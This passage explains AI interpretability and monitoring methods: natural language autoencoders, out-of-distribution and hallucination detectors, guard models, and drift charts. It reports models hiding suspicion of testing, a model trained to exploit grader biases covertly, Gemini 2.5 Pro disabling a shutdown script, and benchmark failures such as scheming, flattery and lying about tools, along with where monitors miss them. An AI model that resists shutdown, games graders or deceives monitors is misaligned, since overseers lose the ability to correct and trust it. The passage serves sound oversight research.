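Natural language autoencoders can also detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated suspicion in Opus 4.6 on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was below 1 per cent in ordinary use of Claude. Rewriting test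 prompts to look more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged.

Those percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model suspected it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing, because few of the 50 tokens came from the passage where the model openly stated its suspicion.

An auditing game was a harder test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the automatic graders used in training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the graders supposedly favoured it. To win, an AI auditor had to identify the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. With a natural language autoencoder and no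 access to the training data, the auditor won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without an autoencoder, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

That is an improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. When the auditor had the documents from the model's first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder added nothing. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor who finds no hidden motive may have examined the wrong layer.

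Compute is another limit. A probe needs one weighted sum per activation, whereas the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens. Running the verbaliser on every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce. An investigator therefore has to choose which moments to examine, perhaps using a probe or the written reasoning to find them.

### Why an early Claude answered in Russian

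In one example, descriptions led researchers to a fault in the training of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. These versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word didn't seem to be the trigger. The descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced vodka with champagne.

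Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five such transcripts, each involving a different language. References to the language of the eventual answer appeared well before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser wasn't naming languages at random. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up faint cues that the user was not a native English speaker and had guessed their native language.

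This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained Russian prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in Russian. A model trained on many such pairs would benefit from guessing the answer's language from slight traces in the English. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

The pairs are the strongest evidence here, since anyone with access to the data can inspect them without trusting the verbaliser. The descriptions helped narrow the search. They also pointed to a specific repair, which is to translate the leftover answers or delete the pairs. Retraining a model on the corrected data would show whether the pairs were the whole cause. Only a developer could have done this investigation, because a customer who received a letter in Russian would have had neither the activations nor the training data.

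### A limit on complete explanations

Every method so far leaves something out. Sparse autoencoders copy activations imperfectly, and graphs built from them have the same gaps. Some of what a network computes may also be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, and that a much larger volume of its processing is automatic.

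Better tools might close some of these gaps. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that no tool can remove. For any input x, any output y and any completely faithful explanation e of how the AI responds to x,

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives output y. Its inverse is the perplexity, so the first term is the log perplexity, which is small when the AI predicts the correct output well. |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The constant c is the same for every AI, input and output. The log perplexity plus the length of the explanation, averaged over a task and ignoring the small terms, must be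 at least the complexity of the task.

The reason is that a completely faithful explanation can form part of a program. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed procedure can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Given those probabilities, a standard code can specify the correct output y in about −log Q(y | x) bits, using fewer bits for likelier outputs. The explanation and the code together produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

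Two invented tasks show when the limit matters. In one, a system receives an account number and must return the account's security key, a string of 1,000 bits that somebody chose by tossing a coin. The key has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A system that always returns the right key has a log perplexity of zero, so a complete explanation of its answer needs about 1,000 bits and in effect has to contain the key. In the other task, the system must produce 1,000 fresh coin tosses. A typical result is just as complex, but nobody can predict it, so the log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The statement that every toss is fair explains the system completely. A complete explanation has to contain the information the system has about the task, but it can leave out the chance variation.

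Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good language model stores too much information for any explanation of it to be both complete and short enough for a person to follow. They recommend explaining the parts that matter for a given use, and writing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. Their advice is sound for systems that produce long texts or images.

The inequality places almost no limit on explanations of a single yes-or-no decision, because a very short program can output "refuse", which makes the right-hand side tiny. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "refuses in 80 per cent of runs" is a complete explanation of what the refund agent does with one customer's file, because it gives the probability of each outcome, but the customer would learn nothing about the reason. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a lender or a shop in withholding reasons, and it isn't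 an argument against a readable formula such as the one Ana's lender uses. It matters more for explanations of the agent's inner workings, since Suzuki and Wang point out that the activations can be treated as part of the output, which makes the output very long.

The theorem also covers only complete explanations, so it doesn't establish how good a short, partial one can be. It allows a complete explanation of a simpler, worse-performing model, because the higher log perplexity makes up the difference. Nobody can calculate the limit for a real task, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

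### The turn to practical uses

The two best-known corporate teams in this field no longer aim to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead choose specific safety problems, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try the simplest methods first.

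One of their examples didn't require activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions were to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the mathematics, and the model then always complied.

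Critics replied that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity with no application in mind, and that demanding visible progress within weeks or years will discourage such work. Nanda and colleagues concede that this may be true and want some researchers to continue curiosity-driven work, but they argue that too many already prefer it. The results on sparse autoencoders partly support their argument, since years of work on a better dictionary didn't beat simple steering in the Sonnet 4.5 case.

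Anthropic described a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by deployed models, where activations have already served as evidence. Lindsey writes that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. But when Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, it called them impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training, and said it tries to confirm their findings by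 independent methods before fully trusting them.

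## Detecting a single unusual input or output

Rerunning an agent or reading its activations takes time, so an investigator first has to know which decisions to examine. A shop whose agent handles a million refund requests can't investigate them all, but it can run an automatic detector on every case and have a person review the suspicious ones.

A case can be unusual, wrong or harmful without being either of the others. An applicant with an income of two million is unusual at Ana's lender, but the formula's decision to approve her is probably correct. If a clerk types Ana's debt ratio as 50 instead of 30, the refusal is wrong but not unusual, because many applicants have a debt ratio of 50. A customer who politely asks the refund agent for another customer's address is making a harmful request in ordinary words.

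Most of the detectors below look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data a model or monitor was built on. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated detecting these inputs and detecting a model's mistakes as separate problems. Later work often uses one as a proxy for the other, or for harm.

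### From reference data to an alert

A detector starts from reference data, a set of cases that the operator accepts as ordinary, such as last year's correctly handled refunds. It gives each new case a score, which is higher for stranger cases. The operator then sets a threshold using ordinary cases that weren't used to build the score. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, where the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 ordinary cases, she sets the threshold so that 99 per cent of their scores fall below it. She needs no examples of faults, which helps when nobody knows what the next fault will look like, but without them she can't tell from the threshold how many faults the detector will catch.

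In the last step, the system acts on the detection by abstaining from a decision, asking a person or blocking the output. Companies that run several specialised agents can also send the request to a more suitable one, as Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) suggest in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. False alarms matter less when the action is mild. Asking a customer to confirm a figure takes her a minute, while blocking her payment may do more damage than the fault would have done.

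Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A second measure, FPR95, is defined in two opposite ways, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Some researchers set the detector to let 95 per cent of ordinary cases pass and report the share of unusual cases that also pass. Others set it to catch 95 per cent of harmful cases and report the share of ordinary cases flagged by mistake.

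### Confidence, energy and distance

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest detector flags cases whose highest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this probability is a poor measure of confidence when taken at face value. A network trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent. Real digits tended to get even higher values, so the AUROC was still 0.90. The method did much worse when the difference was subtle. The AUROC was 0.61 when a program that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text was used to detect words from blogs.

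Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network chooses between approving a refund, refusing it and passing it on, and produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one customer and (14, 11, 10) for another. The top probability is 0.936 in both cases, even though every logit is 10 higher for the second customer. The higher logits may mean that the second input matched far more of the patterns the network learned in training.

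Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by using the energy:

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm of the sum, known as log-sum-exp, is 4.07 for the first customer and 14.07 for the second, so their energies are −4.07 and −14.07. Higher energy counts as more unusual, which makes the first customer's case more suspicious. Adding the largest logit to the energy gives the logarithm of the top probability. This logarithm is −0.07 for both customers, so the addition cancels the difference between their energies.

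In a real example, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a top probability of 1.00 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The log-sum-exp values were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, switching from the top probability to the energy cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar from 51 to 33 per cent over six sets. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, so the energy did better at that threshold without ranking images better in general.

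A third score ignores the logits and measures distance between activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, record the activations h just before the logits for all training examples. They compute the average μ_c for each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which of them rise and fall together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

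D²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If two activations for a single class each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second is much larger because the activations normally rise and fall together, but at (2, −2) they have moved in opposite directions.

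Lee and colleagues tested their method on a network trained on the same kind of photographs. It detected 55 per cent of house-number pictures while accepting 95 per cent of familiar ones. Using the top probability instead detected 32 per cent. Combining several layers and slightly altering each picture before scoring it raised the method's detection rate to 96 per cent.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

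House numbers look nothing like animals, so results on separating the two may overstate how well a detector works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that all of these scores measure the wrong thing. The top probability and the energy reflect how well an input fits the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects whether its activations are far from the usual ones. Neither is the same as whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn the features that distinguish aeroplanes from both, so it may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence.

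A detector can miss an unfamiliar input if the network has not learned the features that set it apart. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network had never needed the features that distinguish a dog from a cat to separate its three classes, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. When Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with scores based on logits, on average more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed as familiar. A detector can also wrongly flag familiar images, because photographs that contain several objects make a network uncertain about the label even when they come from the same collection as its training data.

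The obvious fixes had limited success. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images made it over 10 per cent less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Bigger models did better, but even with the largest, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not fully separate the activations the two produced.

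Their argument rules out any general guarantee, so operators shouldn't treat a low score as proof that an input is familiar. The scores can still rank cases well enough for a particular purpose, even if they don't exactly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Missing an unfamiliar input is harmless if the model handles it correctly, and Li and colleagues say that many users would be better served by a model that copes with a new hospital's scans than by one that flags them.

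Shaheen and Mendelson found the same difference between near and distant cases in text. They recorded which sparse-autoencoder features tended to follow one another from layer to layer on requests within an agent's scope, then flagged requests with unusual sequences. Requests in a similar style but on another topic were much harder to detect than text from a different source. Results for the smaller of their two models fell sharply on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request. For a refund agent, a question about a warranty would probably be much harder to detect than a request for a poem.

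### Conformal p-values

A Mahalanobis distance of 80 means little to a shop manager. A conformal p-value puts any such score on a common scale by ranking it among the scores of ordinary cases:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference cases and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the new case. If 4 of 999 reference cases score at least as high, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. An ordinary new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its probability of landing in the top five is 0.005. This holds however the score works, so even a bad score gives valid p-values, but faults won't get low ones.

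The argument requires the reference cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. If the shop gathered its reference cases in spring and its customers behave differently in December, ordinary December cases may get low p-values far too often. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that the operator must also build the score without using the reference cases.

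Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all the reference sets a company might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this is of limited use to a company that has only one set. If a company with 999 reference cases flags every case with a p-value of at most 0.01, its actual false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of the sets it could have drawn. Bates and colleagues give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 90 per cent, but the adjustment can make real outliers harder to detect.

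A p-value of 0.005 means that 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases look at least this strange. The chance that the case is a fault also depends on how common faults are, so the p-value doesn't imply a 99.5 per cent chance of a fault.

### Asking a language model ten times

A language model can invent an answer even when the input is ordinary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) looks for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model is run again on the same question. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

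Their method asks the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, each group's probability is its share of the answers. The semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose the refund agent has to state how long customers have to return an item. In ten runs it answers 30 days seven times, 14 days twice and 60 days once. The entropy is

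−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 and ten matching ones 0.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 0.691, because it counted every rephrasing as uncertainty. Grouping errors can cause false alarms, as when a model gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the method counted them as different.

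If the policy is 30 days and the agent answers "60 days" all ten times, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't detect consistent errors like this, such as a misconception learned from the training data. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B, a small language model, repeated the same output all ten times for about 12 per cent of its false answers on a standard reading test. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which might expose some of these errors but can't help where a model has firmly learned something false.

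The results also vary widely between tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals that includes it. An operator therefore can't assume the 0.790 will hold for her own customers' questions. For facts such as the return period, looking up the policy takes less computation and also catches errors the model makes consistently.

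### Adapting the scores to text

Ten runs per answer is expensive, and the comparison becomes awkward for long reasoning, where two correct solutions may take different routes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, need only one run. They treat each step of writing as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. For the top-ranked token and an alternative, with logits z₁ and z₂ and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, they calculate

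distance = (z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

when the tokens have no separate constant terms beyond those already in the logits. This is the least that the final activations would have to move before the alternative drew level. A small distance means that a slight change would have produced a different word. They scale these distances by the size of the activations and average them over the likely alternatives and over the whole answer.

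On three sets of reasoning questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 for a small Llama model, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for semantic entropy. It slowed the model by only about 2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, which got three samples per question instead of the ten that Farquhar and colleagues used. The advantage can also shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. An AUROC of 0.69 means that in 31 of 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the score rates the correct answer as more suspicious.

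Averaging over a text's tokens can hide what makes it unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy example in which every ordinary text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unusual text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so a Mahalanobis distance calculated from the averages cannot tell them apart. The paper's method learns which tokens to give more weight before combining them.

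One test of the method used a model that summarises BBC articles. Earlier researchers had noticed that such models, when given CNN articles, often produced the "summary" that all images are copyrighted. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar articles, the ordinary Mahalanobis score let through 92 per cent of CNN articles, while the new method let through 13 per cent. Over four sources of unfamiliar text, the new method let through an average of 4.67 per cent, compared with 27.84 per cent for the best earlier method. In translation from English to French, it reduced the figure only from 77.08 to 70.37 per cent, so an organisation that adopted it because of the summarisation results could easily find that most unfamiliar texts still pass.

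### Unusual conversations and harmful ones

Many companies monitor their language model with a guard model, which is trained on labelled examples to recognise unsafe conversations. It may miss a kind of misbehaviour that its examples didn't include. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them, that treats any clear departure from them as a threat. When set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive posts in one dataset, it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 75 per cent for the best existing safety tool.

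That gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the harmful texts came from one dataset and the safe ones from another. A detector could succeed by picking up the difference in source, and might flag a harmless post just as readily. Ganguly and colleagues partly address this with a separate test on harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and report 75 per cent fewer wrongful refusals than with traditional methods. The approach still assumes that harmful text is unusual, and the polite request for someone's address is a reason to doubt that.

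Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, keep the guard model and add a detector to it. Existing guard models have already seen most known kinds of failure, which makes a fair test difficult. The researchers therefore trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about a failed tool. They call the benchmark MOOD. The combined score is

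S = S_guard + λ × S_unusual

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. All results use a threshold that flags 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. These are the shares caught with guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion weights:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
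|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Tricks that get around safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

With another family of models, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion weights matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger, with 32 billion weights, working alone. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has a strong reason to try a detector before buying a bigger guard model. The combination still missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures and almost all of the lies about tools. Perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict, helped little there because Feng and colleagues averaged it over the conversation,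 so a few odd tokens were lost among many ordinary ones, much as in the toy example.

Combining five guard models instead of adding a detector made average performance slightly worse because the five tended to make the same mistakes. Training on more kinds of failure helped with some unfamiliar kinds but not reliably with others.

Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4 per cent. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore applied only to conversations like those in the reference data. If 2 per cent of a shop's harmless conversations were in Swahili, its overall false-alarm rate would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 98.4, or about 2.9 per cent, and most of the false alarms would affect Swahili speakers. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data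 cut the Swahili rate to 7.6 per cent without lowering the average share of failures caught. Before making this fix, someone has to notice the pattern and check that the added conversations are harmless.

### One million decisions and 100 faults

Suppose an operator checks one million decisions, of which 100 are faulty. Her detector catches 95 per cent of the faults and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is better than most of the results above. It raises 95 true alerts. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 sound decisions, which makes 9,999 false alerts. The precision, or share of flagged cases that are real faults, is

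95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 95 faults, and after a hundred false alerts in a row they may stop looking carefully. Still, faults are 94 times more common among the alerts than among all decisions, of which one in 10,000 is faulty. Accuracy would be a misleading measure of the detector, because one that never raised an alert would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel likewise warn that the AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other.

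Several changes reduce the burden. The figures in this table are invented, apart from the arithmetic:

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold: 0.1% false alarms, 70% of faults caught | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Checking only the 50,000 riskiest decisions, which contain 80 faults | 76 | 499 | 13% |
| Second check that keeps 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 90 | 500 | 15% |

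The stricter threshold misses 25 faults that the original would have caught. Limiting the checks works only if the operator knows where the faults concentrate, for instance in large refunds. The second check looks best, provided the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to Swahili, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms. A different kind of check is safer, such as comparing the agent's statement with the written policy or rerunning the agent on a corrected file. Grouping similar alerts also saves time, because a reviewer who recognises one harmless pattern can clear hundreds of cases together.

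Bates and colleagues propose setting a limit, α, on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are ordinary. The usual procedure sorts the p-values of all m cases from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most α × i / m, and flags the first i cases. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over reference sets.

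However, the number of reference cases limits what the procedure can detect. With 999 reference cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. For a limit of 10 per cent and a million decisions, at least 10,000 cases would have to share that lowest value before the procedure flagged any of them. About 1,000 sound decisions and at most 100 faults would share it, so the procedure would normally flag nothing. To flag the faults, the operator would need roughly 100,000 reference cases and a score that placed nearly all the faults above every reference case.

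## Detecting changes across many decisions

A system can go wrong without producing a single unusual case. Suppose Ana's lender has refused 20 per cent of applicants for years, and this month it refuses 35 per cent. Every refused applicant has an ordinary income and ordinary debts, so a detector that checks cases one at a time raises no alert. The lender will notice the change only if someone tracks the refusal rate. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes.

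### What can change

The lender's records contain inputs x, such as income and debts, and outcomes y, such as whether a borrower repaid. The probability of any combination has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes who applies, and P(y | x) describes how likely an applicant with facts x is to repay. A recession changes P(x) because more applicants have low incomes. The formula may still rank them correctly, and the extra refusals may be justified. A rise in interest rates can change P(y | x), so that people with the same income and debts default more often. Nobody can detect that from the applications alone, because they may look the same as last year's.

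An update to the system can also give the same application a different score. This is the easiest change to test for, because the lender can run last month's applications through both versions and compare the results.

Real causes can be harder to classify. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists common causes of such changes in medical AI. A routine update to patient-record software can redefine a variable that a model uses, so the model receives different numbers even though neither it nor the patients have changed. Hospitals recorded sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more often because payment rules treated it differently from other causes of death.

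### Tests for a change

A two-sample test compares recent cases with reference cases and estimates whether chance could explain the difference. For a share, such as the refusal rate, the usual statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases, and p is the share in the two samples combined. If nothing has changed, z falls outside −2 to 2 only about 5 per cent of the time. A rise from 20 to 30 per cent with 100 applicants in each sample gives a z of 1.6, so it could easily be chance. A rise from 20 to 20.2 per cent with a million applicants in each gives a z of 3.5, but hardly anyone would care about such a small change.

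An analyst can compare whole records by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If its AUROC on held-out records is close to 0.5, the classifier has found no difference. This method can detect changes in how variables combine, such as high debts becoming more common among applicants with low incomes while the overall distributions of debt and income stay the same.

A control chart tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when that number leaves its usual range, often set at three standard deviations either side of the average. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) provide data suitable for such a chart in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted alerts from a sepsis model sold by the American software company Epic Systems, before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19.

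| Days from first case to start of week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

Over the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, which puts the upper limit at 10.3 per cent. The chart would have raised an alarm in the week that began on day 7. A chart of the number of alerts, with an upper limit of 1,047, would not have raised one until two weeks later, because the hospitals had fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained that there were too many alerts. A chart for one hospital would have been noisier, so it might have raised an alarm later.

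Such a chart is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, a weekly chart takes about 44 weeks to raise an alarm, on average. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's figure, μ is the usual average and k is an allowance for normal variation. If k is half a standard deviation and the alarm is set to go off when S exceeds five standard deviations, the same rise takes about 10 weeks to detect.

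The population stability index, common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change across several bands:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shares of applicants with low, middle and high incomes move from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The low band contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041. The total is 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a large change.

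The rule doesn't account for the number of cases. With three bands and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.04, so 0.063 is weak evidence of any change. With 100,000 applicants in each period, the same value is overwhelming evidence of a modest change. The index also can't show whether the change matters to the model's decisions.

### Watching attributions before the outcomes arrive

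A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers repaid. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes monitoring the distribution of feature attributions in the meantime. The operator computes attributions, such as Shapley values, for the training data and for new cases, then trains a classifier to tell from the attributions alone which set a case came from. If the classifier can do this, the model is using its inputs differently, and the operator can examine the classifier to find which attributions changed.

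Ana's lender shows why this could help. Suppose that among applicants without missed payments, everyone's income falls by 5 and everyone's debt ratio falls by 10. Each score loses 5 points for income and gains 5 for debts, so a chart of scores shows no change, but the attributions to income and debts both shift. A test on the raw inputs would catch this too, but it would also raise an alarm if applicants changed their brand of phone, which the formula ignores.

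In tests on synthetic data and on real data such as American census records, Mougan Navarro found that attributions were more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods based on distribution shifts. However, attributions depend only on the model, its inputs and the baseline, so they do not change if the same kinds of applicant start to default more often. The operator must also keep the baseline fixed, because changing it can change the attributions even when the model and its inputs stay the same.

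### Faults in small groups

An average can hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and customers successfully appeal against 5 per cent of its decisions. After an update, it misreads dates in a format that 2 per cent of customers use, and their rate of successful appeals rises to 30 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 5.5 per cent, which is below the chart's upper limit of 5.65 per cent. A separate chart for those 200 customers would show a rise of 16 standard deviations.

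Separate charts produce more false alarms. A chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks, so 200 charts produce one roughly every two weeks. Requiring two alarms in a row removes nearly all of these but delays detection by at least a week. Very small groups remain a problem because a few appeals can double their appeal rate.

Mougan Navarro also compares attributions between groups, which can reveal differences that approval rates do not. For example, a lender might approve equal shares of men and women but refuse men mainly for their debts and women mainly for their incomes.

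Operators often lack even a basic monitoring plan. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after deployment. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that requires a quarterly review of AUROC by subgroup and a new validation if AUROC falls below 0.72.

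### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model generated alerts for 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

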